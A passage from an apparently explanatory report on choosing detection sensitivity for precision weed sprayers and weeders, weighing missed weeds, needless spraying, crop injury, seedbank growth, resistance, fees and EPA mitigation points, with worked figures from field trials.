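| Density: 14.3 weeds per square meter × −0.0110 | −0.157 |
| Threshold: 0.4 × −4.392 | −1.757 |
| **Total** | **2.325** |

This gives p = 0.911, and thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 give the other two published figures. The match depends on using 14.3 weeds per square meter, the highest density in the trial. At 2.4 weeds per square meter, which the paper uses for most of its other predictions, the chances are slightly better, at 92.1%, 75.7% and 56.5%.

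The coefficients also show how much size can make up for a higher threshold. Each extra centimeter of both height and width adds 0.203 to L, while moving from the highest sensitivity to medium subtracts 1.318. At medium, a pigweed therefore has to be about 9 centimeters tall and wide before the sprayer hits it as reliably as it hits a 2.5-centimeter one at the highest setting. Avent and colleagues spot-sprayed their soybean and cotton with glufosinate, which controls weeds over 8 centimeters poorly, so the herbicide may not work on a pigweed that large.

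The next table applies the model to a median-sized weed in each group, in a soybean row at a density of 2.4 weeds per square meter. The broadcast and lowest-sensitivity columns are the published figures, and the two columns between them were calculated from the model's coefficients.

| Weed group (median height × width) | Broadcast | Highest | Medium | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morningglories (3.8 × 5.1 cm) | 99.6% | 98% | 93% | 84.4% |
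| Grasses (3.2 × 5.1 cm) | 99.1% | 96% | 85% | 70.3% |
| Low, spreading broadleaf weeds (1.3 × 1.3 cm) | 99.1% | 95% | 84% | 68.8% |
| Velvetleaf and prickly sida (1.3 × 1.5 cm) | 98.9% | 94% | 80% | 62.9% |
| Yellow nutsedge (7.6 × 8.3 cm) | 98.5% | 92% | 75% | 55.8% |
| Pigweeds (1.9 × 2.5 cm) | 98.0% | 89% | 69% | 48.3% |

The paper's abstract gives the range for pigweeds "across sensitivity settings" as 98.0% to 48.3%, but the 98.0% figure is for broadcast spraying. The highest sensitivity setting hits about 89%.

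Pigweeds come last in the table partly because they were small. At equal size, yellow nutsedge is harder to hit, probably because its leaves are thin and upright and the cameras are above it. For the same reason, a weed's width predicted a hit better than its height did, so a farmer who scouts a field before choosing a setting should measure both. Weeds in the crop row were slightly harder to hit than those between rows. The crop itself made no significant difference.

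The model assumes that the threshold shifts the log-odds equally for every species and size. It also treats each weed as an independent observation, although weeds in one plot shared the same light, crop and pass of the sprayer. The published 95% interval for a 2.5-centimeter pigweed at medium sensitivity, 69% to 84%, is therefore probably too narrow. Deere has updated the system since 2022, and Avent and colleagues say their results may underestimate the performance of current machines.

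Deere and its subsidiary Blue River Technology paid for the research and supplied the test sprayer, and three of the 12 authors work for Blue River. These ties are a reason for caution, but the main result is unfavorable to the product, since the sprayer missed nearly half of the small pigweeds at its lowest setting.

### Hits on weeds the detector missed

Dye also marks weeds that the detector missed, because spray aimed at one weed lands on its neighbors. In a February 2025 customer guide, LandMark, a John Deere dealer, gives figures for a boom 36 inches up with nozzles 15 inches apart. A single weed opens nine nozzles, spanning ten feet of boom, if their fans spread 120 degrees, and five if they spread 80 degrees.

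Avent and colleagues used nozzles with spray angles of at least 100 degrees and say that these wide fans probably inflated their hit rates. Their figures are therefore a good guide for a sprayer with similar nozzles, but too optimistic for one that has narrow fans or opens a single nozzle per weed.

The same effect may explain why weed density made no significant difference to the hit rate. Earlier research suggested that dense weeds would be harder to detect because they hide one another, but spray aimed at the visible weeds may have covered the hidden ones.

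Narrower sprays waste less herbicide, up to a point. Petelewicz, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation-based nozzle density optimization for maximized efficacy*, simulated spraying spotted spurge, a weed, in bermudagrass turf. Going from one nozzle to 12 across the same band of ground improved precision and saved herbicide, but 24 nozzles were not significantly more precise than 12. LandMark still recommends wide fans because it puts killing weeds ahead of saving herbicide. A farmer who switches to narrow fans to save herbicide may need to raise the sensitivity to keep hitting the same share of weeds.

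### Weed coverage and area sprayed

The usual score in research on weed detectors is mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds and outlines objects in images. Researchers compare each box the detector draws with the box a person drew around the same plant. They divide the area the two boxes share by the area the two cover together, and count the detection as correct only if the result reaches a set minimum. They then average precision over all levels of recall and, in the common version, over ten different minimums.

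This score can penalize errors that don't matter to a sprayer. Suppose a weed fills a square 4 centimeters wide and the detector draws a box of the right size 2 centimeters to one side. The two boxes share 8 of the 24 square centimeters they cover together, which gives a score of 0.33. If the minimum is 0.5, that counts as both a false detection and a missed weed. But even a narrow nozzle wets a strip about 10 centimeters wide, so it would probably hit the plant.

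Mean average precision also can't be used to compare sensitivity settings. It averages over the detector's whole range of thresholds, so it stays the same when the operator changes the setting.

Salazar Gomez and colleagues propose two measures that suit spot spraying better. Weed coverage rate is the share of weeds that lie wholly inside the sprayed area, whether or not the detector found them. Area sprayed is the share of the ground that gets herbicide. Both depend on the threshold and nozzle width, and a farmer can put a price on each.

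In the 2023 version of their simulation, detectors with higher mean average precision did not cover more of the weeds in the Belgian sugar beet images. The mismatch between detection score and coverage was greater on images from fields near Lincoln, in England. In the 2021 version, the best detectors scored only 34.6 out of 100 for weeds there. In the 2023 version, detectors from the same family, YOLO, covered close to 100% of the weeds, but only by making many false detections and spraying a much larger area than the other detectors. Coverage needs to be reported with the area sprayed, because coverage alone would make such a detector look excellent.

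Together they also give the false positive rate, F, the quantity missing from the dye trial. If b is again the base rate, R the share of weedy patches that the machine sprays and S the share of all patches that it sprays, then

F = (S − b × R) / (1 − b)

In a hypothetical field, 10% of patches hold a weed. At a high sensitivity, the machine sprays 90% of the weedy patches and 30% of the field, so F is 23%. At a lower sensitivity, it sprays 70% of the weedy patches and 12% of the field, so F is 6%. For every 100 patches, the higher sensitivity sprays 18 more, two with a weed and 16 without. If a missed weed costs 20 cents and a needless spray costs 1 cent, as in the earlier soybean example, the 18 extra sprays save 40 cents and waste 16 cents.

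A field trial can supply all of these numbers if someone marks the weeds, counts the weedy patches and records which nozzles opened. The dye trial gives the hit rate for each setting but not the area sprayed, so it can't show how much unnecessary spraying each setting causes.

### Efficacy, Balanced and Savings

In *Evaluating ONE SMART SPRAY for weed control in midwestern U.S. corn*, Barnhart, Proctor and colleagues (2025) measured both weeds and herbicide, though less directly. ONE SMART SPRAY, from a joint venture of Bosch and BASF, recognizes the bands where crop rows run and sprays green plants between them. Its settings, from lowest threshold to highest, are Efficacy, Balanced and Savings. The threshold values are a trade secret.

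The researchers compared these settings with broadcast spraying under four herbicide programs, in Kansas in 2022 and 2023 and in Illinois in 2023. Six weeks after the in-crop spraying, they estimated by eye how much of the ground between the middle rows was weedy. They calculated herbicide costs from the sprayer's as-applied maps, which record where its nozzles opened, but did not check those maps on the ground.

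The table shows weed cover in one field and the season's herbicide cost in another, both in 2023.

| Setting | Weed cover, Kansas soybean | Herbicide cost per hectare, Illinois corn |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 1.75% | $188 |
| Efficacy | 3.36% | $129 |
| Balanced | 5.47% | $158 |
| Savings | 4.43% | $128 |

In the soybean field, weed cover under the Efficacy setting did not differ significantly from weed cover under broadcast spraying, while Balanced and Savings left more weeds. Efficacy may still control weeds less well than broadcast, since its weed cover was nearly twice as high and there were only five replications. Balanced also had more weeds than Savings in one field and a higher cost in the other. A higher threshold should leave more weeds and cost less, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

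The setting had no significant effect on weed cover in the 2023 Kansas corn or in either Illinois crop. The Illinois soybean field was dry at planting and had rain later, so many weeds came up after the last spraying, when no setting could affect them. Judging a setting by the weeds present six weeks later has this weakness because the count includes weeds that the sprayer missed, weeds that survived the herbicide and weeds that had not yet emerged, whereas dye isolates the first group. Where the researchers harvested grain, yield did not differ between settings.

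The herbicide program often mattered more than the setting. Plots that received only spot spraying, with no residual herbicide, were generally among the weediest. In soybean, the program whose plots were least weedy applied a base dose everywhere and added more where the machine detected weeds. WSSA's *Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI’s Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (2026) puts the savings in its headline, but also quotes one of the researchers saying that broadcast residual herbicides are still needed.

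In 2023, the only year with usable cost data, the Efficacy setting never cost significantly more than Balanced or Savings. Every spot-sprayed plot used Efficacy for the application at planting, so the settings differed only in the later, in-crop pass. In most programs, the season's bill also included herbicide that the sprayer broadcast whatever the setting. The setting could therefore have changed the area sprayed in the crop without making much difference to the total bill. The costs exclude subscription fees.

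BASF and two grower-funded organizations helped pay for the study, and one of its authors, a BASF employee, ran the Illinois experiments.

### When the sprayer falls back to broadcast

In the 2023 Kansas corn, the sensitivity setting sometimes had no effect. The plants were at the five-leaf stage, and their leaves hid much of the ground between the rows. When the sprayer could not detect that ground clearly, it switched to broadcast spraying regardless of the setting. Kansas State University puts the average saving at $17.41 per acre in this corn, against $50 in soybean. The corn field also had more weeds, so the switch to broadcast explains only part of the difference.

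Fallback can spoil a comparison of settings, because the sprayer covers the same ground under Efficacy and Savings while it is in fallback. Researchers should record when and where fallback happens and analyze those stretches separately. See & Spray also has a fallback mode, and LandMark lists boom height, nozzle speed, camera problems and a nozzle moving backward as triggers. It tells customers to set the fallback to broadcast. When the crop is too tall for the cameras, LandMark suggests that turning See & Spray off may be better than risking a second pass against larger weeds.

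### Similar control, very different savings

Two Nebraska trials show why a result of "as good as broadcast" should be reported with the area sprayed. In *Targeted weed management with precision sprayers in corn and soybean*, Leise, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested a Greeneye sprayer in corn in 2022 and a John Deere sprayer in soybean in 2023. Weed control was similar to broadcast spraying in both years, but the savings were 94% and 87% in the two corn passes and no more than 5% in soybean.

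The soybean had received no residual herbicide, and weeds were abundant. A sprayer that saves 5% treats nearly the whole field, so its results should match broadcast spraying even if its detector is poor. That trial therefore provides almost no evidence about missed weeds.

The corn trial is more informative, although the first tank broadcast herbicide over every plot and the savings apply only to the second. The first tank alone controlled 77% of giant foxtail, a grass. Adding the second tank raised control to 94% when it spot sprayed and 99% when it broadcast. The difference between 94% and 99% was not significant, but spot spraying may still have missed some foxtail. Avent and colleagues add that the sensitivity setting could have affected the results with the John Deere sprayer.

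### When to choose a sensitive setting

Barnhart and colleagues recommend the Efficacy setting. LandMark recommends high sensitivity for normal spraying and the highest setting where there is velvetleaf. In the Arkansas fact sheet *Optimizing John Deere See & Spray™*, Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues recommend at least high sensitivity for pigweed and report that the lowest setting left more Palmer amaranth after three years.

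The costs support this advice for a crop that tolerates the herbicide. Moving from medium to the highest sensitivity hits about 18 more of every 100 small pigweeds. If a missed weed costs 20 cents and a needless spray costs 1 cent, the change is worthwhile as long as it adds no more than 356 needless sprays per 100 pigweeds. Even the highest setting's threshold of 0.4 is far above the 0.048 that those costs imply, although the two are directly comparable only if Deere's scores are calibrated.

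A second pass is a poor substitute for a high sensitivity setting on the first. Labels require 5 to 10 days between glufosinate applications, depending on the crop, and the usual advice is to wait 14. Young Palmer amaranth can grow 29 centimeters in a week, so a seedling that the first pass misses may be too large to kill by the second.

Farmers still have reasons to turn the sensitivity down. Avent and colleagues mention herbicide bills and the US Environmental Protection Agency's strategy for reducing endangered species' exposure to herbicides. John Deere's fee for each unsprayed acre reduces the savings from spraying less, but the company now also sells an unlimited annual license for $28,000, equal to the fee on 5,600 unsprayed in-crop acres. A farmer with that license saves the full price of the herbicide on each additional unsprayed acre, and so has slightly more reason to turn the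 sensitivity down than one who pays by the acre.

The lowest sensitivity suits jobs in which missing a small weed does little harm. One is removing volunteer crop plants, which grow from seed spilled at an earlier harvest and are usually large enough to detect. Another is giving large weeds an extra dose when the broadcast boom already treats the small ones.

The case for high sensitivity weakens when the herbicide can injure the crop. Barnhart and colleagues offer reassurance about crop safety only for herbicide-tolerant crops whose growers follow the product labels. If each needless spray also destroyed 10 cents' worth of crop (an invented figure), the 18 additional pigweeds would justify 32 needless sprays instead of 356.

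Todd Frey, the Ontario contractor, may soon face this choice. According to Sprayers 101, he plans to use See & Spray on identity-preserved soybeans, which growers keep separate from other beans for particular buyers. The usual broadcast application visibly burns these plants, though they recover. Frey hopes two targeted passes will control the weeds better and avoid the burn. Nozzle width will matter as well as sensitivity, because a wide spray also lands on the beans around a correctly detected weed.

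## Weighing this year's herbicide saving against later years' weeds

At its lowest sensitivity, a See & Spray machine hits only about half of the small pigweeds it passes. The farmer saves herbicide that season, but the missed weeds can shed seed that sprouts for years. A one-season trial can't show how the saving compares with the cost of those later weeds.

### Three seasons on the same plots

Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025), in *Weed Population Impacts Using Targeted Herbicide Applications with See & Spray*, followed the same soybean plots at Keiser, Arkansas, from 2022 to 2024. They compared broadcast application with spot spraying at the highest and lowest sensitivity, with six plots per treatment. Every plot received the same broadcast residual herbicide at planting. The treatments differed in two later passes, each combining herbicides for standing weeds with another residual.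 Spot-sprayed plots got those later residuals only where nozzles opened, as they would from a single-tank sprayer.

Before each harvest, the researchers counted the Palmer amaranth plants that had survived to reproduce, known as escapes. To estimate the seedbank, they took 20 soil cores from each plot at the start and end of the trial, spread the soil in greenhouse trays and counted the seedlings that came up over four rounds of watering. They froze the soil after each round.

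| | Broadcast | Highest sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the two later passes, per hectare | $227.22 | $140.89 | $118.57 |
| Escapes per hectare, three-year average | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
| Seedlings per square meter of soil, 2022 | 780 | 569 | 634 |
| Seedlings per square meter of soil, 2024 | 1,563 | 1,645 | 2,880 |
| Rise in the seedbank, per square meter | 783 | 1,077 | 2,246 |
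| Soybean yield, kilograms per hectare | 4,220 | 4,350 | 4,480 |

The highest setting cost 38% less than broadcast spraying, and the seedbank in its plots did not grow significantly faster. The lowest setting saved another $22.32 per hectare but left four times as many escapes as the highest. Weeds standing at spraying time in the lowest-setting plots rose from 867 per hectare in 2022 to 2,870 in 2023 and 11,300 in 2024.

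*Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* (Lovett, 2025), the University of Arkansas's account of the trial, gives too high a figure for seedbank growth at the lowest setting, 280% a year. The published paper has a similar figure, 262% a year, but for weeds standing at spraying time. The seedbank grew about 4.5-fold over the whole trial.

The paper's abstract, however, describes the other two treatments too favorably. It reports no increase in the seedbank under either, yet seedling counts doubled under broadcast and nearly tripled at the highest setting. Some of that seed may have come from neighboring plots, because the plots were less than 8 meters wide, the combine blew chaff between them, and Palmer amaranth can spread more than 5 meters in a year. Such mixing would shrink the differences between treatments, so the lowest setting may be worse than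 the table shows.

Missed weeds were probably only part of the cause. Even after subtracting the weeds missed in the first pass, the lowest-sensitivity plots had 4,310 weeds per hectare at the second pass, against 989 at the highest sensitivity and 840 under broadcast. Less ground had received the residual herbicide that stops seedlings from emerging, because fewer nozzles had opened, and the soil also held more seed by then. The trial can't separate these effects. A farmer who broadcasts the residual from a second tank would probably see a smaller increase in weeds from using the lowest setting.

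The yields are harder to explain. Plots sprayed at the lowest setting yielded 260 kilograms per hectare more than broadcast plots, a significant difference. Avent and colleagues suggest that soybean plants spend energy breaking down herbicide, even herbicide they tolerate, and grow better without it. But the lowest and highest settings sprayed clearly different areas only in the first pass (41% and 58% of the ground). John Deere reports an average gain of 131 kilograms per hectare over broadcast from trials it sponsored in seven states, so some benefit from spot spraying is plausible. The evidence that the lowest setting yields more than the highest is much weaker. The escaped weeds were too sparse, at one per 7 square meters, to reduce that year's yield much.

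Deere's subsidiary Blue River Technology and the farmer-funded United Soybean Board paid for the trial. It covered one site, which received an effective residual herbicide at planting. Results could be quite different in a field with a weaker residual herbicide.

### What later weeds would have to cost

If a farmer uses the lowest setting every year, its extra saving disappears once the additional weeds cost $22.32 per hectare per year. Counting the yield difference between the two settings, 130 kilograms (4.8 bushels) per hectare, raises this break-even cost. At an illustrative soybean price of $10 a bushel, the difference is worth $47.77, and the break-even cost becomes $70.09. Each $1 change in the price per bushel changes the break-even cost by $4.78.

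The farmer might instead use the lowest setting for three years, switch back, and deal with the larger seedbank over the next five. The farmer can also divide the saving by the 1,037 additional escapes per hectare to get the saving per escape.

| Break-even cost of the additional weeds | Without the yield gain | With the yield gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest setting every year, per hectare per year | $22.32 | $70.09 |
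| Three years of use, then five years of extra cost, per hectare per year | $13.39 | $42.05 |
| Per additional escape | 2.2 cents | 6.8 cents |

The last row shows that, without the yield gain, the lowest sensitivity pays only if each additional Palmer amaranth that goes to seed costs less than 2.2 cents. At a wage of $15 an hour (an invented figure), 2.2 cents pays for about five seconds of someone's time to find the plant and pull it up.

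Even $22.32 may overstate the gap between the two settings. Machine, fuel and labor costs are the same at both, so the gap should come only from herbicide and Deere's fee. At the trial's prices and average areas sprayed, the lowest setting saves $18.66 of herbicide and adds $2.20 in fees, which leaves about $16.

Another broadcast pass with glufosinate, one of the trial's herbicides, would cost $63.32 per hectare, including the sprayer. Without the yield gain, the lowest setting would lose money if the additional weeds made that pass necessary more than about one year in three. With the yield gain, it would gain $7 even if the farmer needed the pass every year. The financial case for the lowest setting therefore depends mostly on the yield gain, which is the least certain number in the calculation.

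The herbicide saving could also shrink as weeds spread, because the sprayer opens more nozzles in a weedier field. Each extra percentage point of ground sprayed in the first pass costs about 94 cents per hectare after the fee, so an increase of 24 points would use up the $22.32. The trial had not shown this effect after three years.

### Economic thresholds and the zero threshold

Weed scientists have long used an economic threshold to decide whether a field needs spraying. San Martín, Andújar and colleagues (2016), in *Weed Decision Threshold as a Key Factor for Herbicide Reductions*, define it as the weed density at which the cost of spraying equals the benefit it brings that year. This threshold is a number of plants per square meter, not a detector's score. In a simple version,

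threshold density = C / (V × L × K)

where C is the cost of spraying a hectare, V is the value of the crop on it, L is the share of yield that one weed per square meter takes, and K is the share of weeds that the herbicide kills.

For the $63.32 glufosinate pass and a soybean crop worth $1,600 per hectare, the threshold is 0.88 weeds per square meter, or about 8,800 per hectare, if L is 5% and K is 90% (both invented figures). By that rule, removing the 1,380 escapes that the lowest setting left at Keiser would not be worth the cost. The rule covers only this year's harvest, so it leaves out any later losses from the seed those plants shed.

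San Martín and colleagues simulated patch spraying in a weedy Spanish cornfield with thresholds of 6 and 12 plants per square meter. The higher threshold saved more herbicide. Johnsongrass exceeded 6 plants per square meter in 52% of the plot's small cells and exceeded 12 in 32%, so raising the threshold would leave another fifth of the plot unsprayed with 6 to 12 plants per square meter. The simulation counts an unsprayed cell as an error only if its weed density exceeds the chosen threshold, so raising the threshold can make spraying look more accurate while leaving more weeds alive.

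Some weed scientists argue for a threshold of zero for Palmer amaranth, meaning that no plant should set seed. Their main evidence is an experiment reported in *In-Field Movement of Glyphosate-Resistant Palmer Amaranth* (Norsworthy, Griffith and colleagues, 2014). In February 2008, the researchers sowed 20,000 seeds in one square meter of each of four cotton fields that had no history of the weed. This was a cautious estimate of what one surviving female would shed, since a large plant can produce 1.8 million seeds. The seeds were resistant to glyphosate, the only herbicide the researchers used.

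In the first season, the weed occupied 0.56% of the fields and had no measurable effect on yield. Rain had probably carried some seeds more than 100 meters downhill. By the second year, the weed had reached the edges of every field and infested over 20% of the area. In the third, it covered at least 95%, and the cotton was impossible to harvest. A farmer following an economic threshold would have done nothing in the first year, when removing the weed would have been cheapest. For the soybean farmer in the example, one lost crop would cancel about 70 years of saving $22.32 a year.

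University of Illinois Extension's *New Weed Science article supports zero tolerance strategy* (2014) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "a single escape is way too many" for this species. The experiment shows how much damage one plant's seed can do, but not that zero is the best target, because no field received a zero-tolerance program for comparison and the only herbicide used was one the weed could survive. A farmer who uses several effective herbicides should see much slower spread.

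Economic models that count several seasons also support stricter control than one-season thresholds do, but not always zero tolerance. Griffin's preliminary review, *Is Zero Tolerance an Optimal Weed Management Strategy?* (2015), notes that zero tolerance was never the recommended strategy in one set of models aimed at running down the seedbank. *Thresholds to nowhere?*, from the British crop protection body BCPC, argues that preventing a small rise in the seedbank may not justify spraying very sparse weeds. That seems right for weeds that shed few seeds and have no history of resistance, but a target close to zero is better supported for Palmer amaranth.

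A grower can adopt a zero threshold for weeds without setting the sprayer's decision threshold to zero, which would mean broadcast application. Even broadcast application let 268 weeds per hectare escape at Keiser. To reach zero, someone has to remove the survivors before they seed, whatever the sprayer's setting, and a high sensitivity leaves fewer of them to find.

### How misses may speed herbicide resistance

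A herbicide selects for resistance by killing susceptible plants and leaving the few that can survive it. A plant that the spray misses survives whether or not it is resistant, so the miss itself does not select for resistance, and the danger comes from what happens afterwards.

More surviving weeds mean more seedlings the next year, which raises the chance that one carries a rare mutation for herbicide resistance. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that one seedling in ten million carries such a mutation. A 1,000-hectare farm with the Keiser trial's 2022 density of 867 weeds per hectare would average 0.09 resistant plants. At the 11,300 weeds per hectare that the lowest setting reached in 2024, it would average 1.1.

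Missed weeds also keep growing. At Keiser, many weeds that the first pass missed at the lowest setting were too large for the second pass to control. Large plants can survive a dose that would kill seedlings, so a plant with only partial resistance may live to pass it on. But weeds that escape the spray altogether also pass on genes for susceptibility, which could slow the spread of resistance.

The trial measured the growth in weed numbers but didn't test whether the weeds had become more resistant. Avent and colleagues infer a higher risk of resistance from that growth and call for research to measure it. Resistance is already common. They cite an Arkansas population of Palmer amaranth that resists herbicides with seven modes of action. In Australia, resistance affects 43% of cropping land on average, according to *The economics of precision weed management* (2026) from GRDC, the country's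 grains research body.

Spot spraying could also slow resistance if farmers spend the savings on better herbicides. Sprayers 101's *The Economics of Spot Sprays* recommends spending them on tank mixes, because a weed is less likely to survive several effective herbicides at once. If broadcast herbicide costs $20 an acre, for example, a sprayer that treats half the field could apply a $40-an-acre mix for the same herbicide bill. This recommendation isn't evidence that farmers spend the savings this way.

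### Weeds that look like crops

A sprayer that recognizes plants by their appearance could also select for weeds that it fails to recognize. Hand weeding has had this effect in rice fields. Over many generations, people pulled the barnyard grass they could tell apart from rice, and some forms of the weed came to resemble rice seedlings.

The same could happen in a field sprayed by machine if whether the machine misses a weed depends on an inherited trait. If a sprayer killed 90% of ordinary weeds but 55% of those with a more crop-like leaf, the crop-like plants would survive 4.5 times as often. Starting from one plant in a thousand, they would be the majority after five generations. Real change would be slower, because this assumes that the trait is fully inherited, that nothing else kills the weeds and that no older seed remains in the soil.

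Weeds can also escape the sprayer without looking like soybean. In the dye trial, small weeds and thin, upright ones were harder to hit, so a sprayer might favor weeds that emerge late or grow upright. A residual herbicide or an occasional broadcast pass would weaken this selection, since neither depends on a weed's appearance. Developers can also retrain the detector on the plants it misses. At Keiser, the detection software changed from year to year as Deere updated its commercial machines.

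For spot sprayers, this is still an argument by analogy. The Keiser researchers counted weeds and seedlings but did not compare the leaves or growth of later generations with those of the first. A simple test would be to grow seed from escapes alongside seed from sprayers' untreated check strips, then run the same detector over both sets of plants.

### Who bears the costs

The farmer pays for needless herbicide in the same year, but someone else may bear the cost of the seedbank. Griffin notes that weed escapes affect long-term land values as well as current profit. A tenant whose lease ends next year could keep the herbicide saving and leave the weeds to the landowner. In the Ontario example from Sprayers 101, contractor Todd Frey charges $17 an acre for spot spraying and passes on a $6 fee for each unsprayed acre. His customer, unlike that tenant, gets both any herbicide saving and any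 missed weeds.

Missed weeds and unnecessary spraying can both harm neighboring farms. Palmer amaranth seed travels in water and on harvest machinery, and Norsworthy and colleagues cite research in Georgia in which pollen carried glyphosate resistance up to 300 meters. Spray can also drift off the field. *A potent weedkiller can drift for miles, killing crops and trees* (Bauer, 2026) reports on the continuing dispute over dicamba, a herbicide used on tolerant soybean and cotton. A machine that sprays less dicamba reduces the amount that can drift, but some of that benefit is lost if the weeds it misses lead to another pass later in the season.

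Consumers might benefit from lower residues in food, but the Keiser trial provides no evidence on this because the researchers measured the grain's weight and moisture and did not test it for herbicide. Residues depend on the product and how close to harvest it is sprayed, so halving the area treated early in the season does not necessarily halve the residue in the beans.

The link is more direct for streams and the land around a field. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mitigation Menu Measure Descriptions* explains that treating a smaller area leaves less pesticide to move with runoff. The farmer's herbicide bill includes none of these wider harms, so a threshold set from that bill alone ignores them.

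### Fees and break-even herbicide prices

How a company charges for its detector can make a low or high sensitivity more attractive. The effects below are inferences from prices, since the Arkansas studies did not record why operators chose their settings.

In 2023, according to *The Economics of Spot Sprays*, detection fees ran from $3 to $4 an acre, though Greeneye charged nothing. Bilberry, a detection company, charged once a season, while Deere charged for each use. A fee on every acre covered may discourage a farmer from using the detector, but it is the same at every sensitivity. Under Deere's later fee of $5 per unsprayed acre, the farmer pays more at a low sensitivity because more ground is left unsprayed.

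At Keiser, this fee reduced the lowest setting's herbicide advantage over the highest by about 12%, which gives farmers a small incentive to choose higher sensitivity. Under the flat annual license, that incentive disappears and Deere earns the same at every setting.

Whether the machine pays at all depends mostly on the price of the herbicide. Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, in *Opportunity Costs to Consider when Adopting See & Spray Technology*, used Deere's records from about 16,000 commercial fields. On average, the machines sprayed 46% of the ground in soybean, and half of the soybean fields fell between 25% and 66%. The savings they calculate closely follow this formula:

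saving per acre = share unsprayed × (herbicide price − $5) − added machine cost

The single-tank Premium model costs $3.07 an acre more to own and run than an ordinary new sprayer, and the dual-tank Ultimate costs $5.84 more. In soybean, the Premium therefore breaks even when the herbicide costs about $10.70 an acre, and the Ultimate at about $15.80. The Premium figure may now be lower, because the calculation uses a top speed of 12 miles per hour, which Deere has since raised to 15.

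A related analysis by Avent et al. gives almost the same break-even prices. It also reports that the machines detected weeds on 15.8% of the area at the highest sensitivity and 5.1% at the lowest. Some of that difference may come from farmers choosing low settings for clean fields, so the figures don't show how much a given farmer would save by turning the sensitivity down.

With a $20 herbicide, the Premium saves about $5 an acre in soybean, so recovering the extra $100,000 it costs takes about 20,000 acres. The Keiser trial gives a much shorter payback at the highest setting, between 266 and 1,229 hectares (about 660 to 3,000 acres), but assumes a $40,000 upgrade to an existing sprayer and herbicides that average $37 an acre per pass. The more relevant estimate for a buyer is the one whose machine and herbicides are closest to their own.

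Neither estimate includes the cost of later weeds. *The Economics of Spot Sprays* shows that even a modest charge for misses can more than double the herbicide price at which spot spraying breaks even. If a sprayer treats 20% of a field and the fee is $4 an acre, spot spraying is cheaper than broadcast spraying once the herbicide costs more than $5 an acre. Adding $5 an acre for misses, about the cost of running the sprayer over the field again, raises the break-even price to $11.25 by the article's formula, although its text gives $14.

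### EPA's points for unsprayed ground

Regulation may add another reason to spray less. EPA's Herbicide Strategy is meant to protect endangered species from herbicides that drift or wash off fields. Under it, a product's label can require farmers to earn points by taking measures against runoff. EPA's *Purpose and Background of Mitigation Menu* (2024) directs farmers to the label for the number they need. The Weed Science Society of America (WSSA) expected the first label changes within one to three years and the full process to take several more.

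EPA's *Mitigation Menu* (2025) awards these points for leaving part of a field untreated:

| Share of the field not treated | Points |
|---|---|
| 10% to under 30% | 2 |
| 30% to under 60% | 3 |
| 60% or more | 4 |

At Keiser, the highest sensitivity setting left an average of 42% of the ground unsprayed in the first pass and 51% in the second. The lowest left 59% and 52%. All four averages fall in the three-point band, although the trial paper lists both settings at two points. Turning the sensitivity down would therefore have earned no extra points on average, but it could in a single field, especially in the first pass, where the lowest setting averaged close to 60%. According to the Arkansas fact sheet, which draws on commercial records, farmers should earn at least two points 96% of the time, three 79% of the time and four 44% of the time.

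The points depend on how much ground is left unsprayed, regardless of whether weeds are growing there. EPA specifies that the treated area should be large enough to control the pest and manage resistance, but the menu sets no minimum hit rate. A farmer who is one point short has safer options than lowering the sprayer's sensitivity. Keeping a record of the measures used on the farm earns one point, and a field with a slope of 3% or less earns two.

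## Setting lasers, hoes and other tools that can kill the crop

A needless spray does little harm to soybean that tolerates the herbicide. But a laser, a hoe blade or a squirt of glyphosate on sugar beet that doesn't tolerate it injures or kills the plant, so mistaking a crop plant for a weed (a false positive) becomes the more harmful error. A lettuce cut down by a hoe is lost for the season, while a missed weed will usually still be there on the next pass.

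In the earlier lettuce example, cutting a lettuce plant cost 50 cents and missing a weed cost 5, so the threshold was 0.91. If a later pass will kill four of every five weeds that this one leaves, a miss costs about 1 cent and the threshold rises to 50 / (50 + 1), or 0.98. On the last pass of the season, no later pass will correct a miss, so the threshold should go back to 0.91.

Some growers leave weeds on purpose. Colquhoun (2025) describes a Wisconsin onion farm that had its laser weeder skip yellow nutsedge because treating it slowed the machine too much. Hand weeders could pull the nutsedge later. But a laser has only a short time to correct a miss, because lasers work best on weeds with no more than two leaves, according to a 2026 field-day summary from Rutgers University.

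### Potatoes among sugar beets

*Application-Specific Evaluation of a Weed-Detection Algorithm for Plant-Specific Spraying* (Ruigrok, van Henten and colleagues, 2020) describes an early field test of a robot that sprayed glyphosate on volunteer potatoes in Dutch sugar beet. These potatoes grow from tubers left by an earlier crop and spread disease, and Dutch law requires farmers to remove them. The robot had to kill more than 95% of the potatoes while killing fewer than 5% of the beets.

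The sprayer met both limits, spraying 96% of the potatoes and 3% of the beets. However, the researchers had planted the potatoes by hand, in a field that also supplied some of the training images, so the result is weak evidence of how the sprayer would perform on other farms.

The detector found only 57% of the potatoes in single images. But the cameras photographed each plant up to three times, and one detection was enough to open a nozzle. Counted that way, the detector found 83%. The spray also hit undetected potatoes beside detected ones, because each nozzle wetted a strip 10 centimeters wide. This wide spray also caused about half of the beet losses.

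Acting on any one of three looks raises both kinds of detection. If each look finds a potato with probability r and mistakes a beet for one with probability f, and the looks are independent, the chances over three looks are

1 − (1 − r)³ and 1 − (1 − f)³

A recall of 57% becomes 92%, and a 1% error rate on beets becomes 3%. The real gain in recall was smaller, partly because potatoes near the overlit edge of an image were hard to detect. If the robot instead required two "potato" classifications out of three, recall would be 60% and the error rate only 0.03% under the formula's assumptions. That rule would suit a lettuce hoe better than a robot that has to remove nearly every potato.

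The percentages also don't show how many beets the robot kills for each potato. Ruigrok and colleagues cite an earlier machine that controlled 77% of the potatoes and killed 1% of the beets. Their test images showed about 8.4 beets for every potato. For every 100 potatoes in a field with that mix, the newer robot would kill 19 more potatoes and 17 more beets than the earlier machine. Switching to the newer robot pays only if a surviving potato costs at least nine-tenths as much as a lost beet.

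### Detecting the crop or detecting the weed

A weed-first machine strikes the plants it recognizes as weeds. A crop-first machine recognizes the crop, spares it and strikes every other plant. They treat unrecognized plants in opposite ways:

| Plant the software fails to recognize | Weed-first machine | Crop-first machine |
|---|---|---|
| Crop plant | Spares it, unless it looks like a weed | Kills it |
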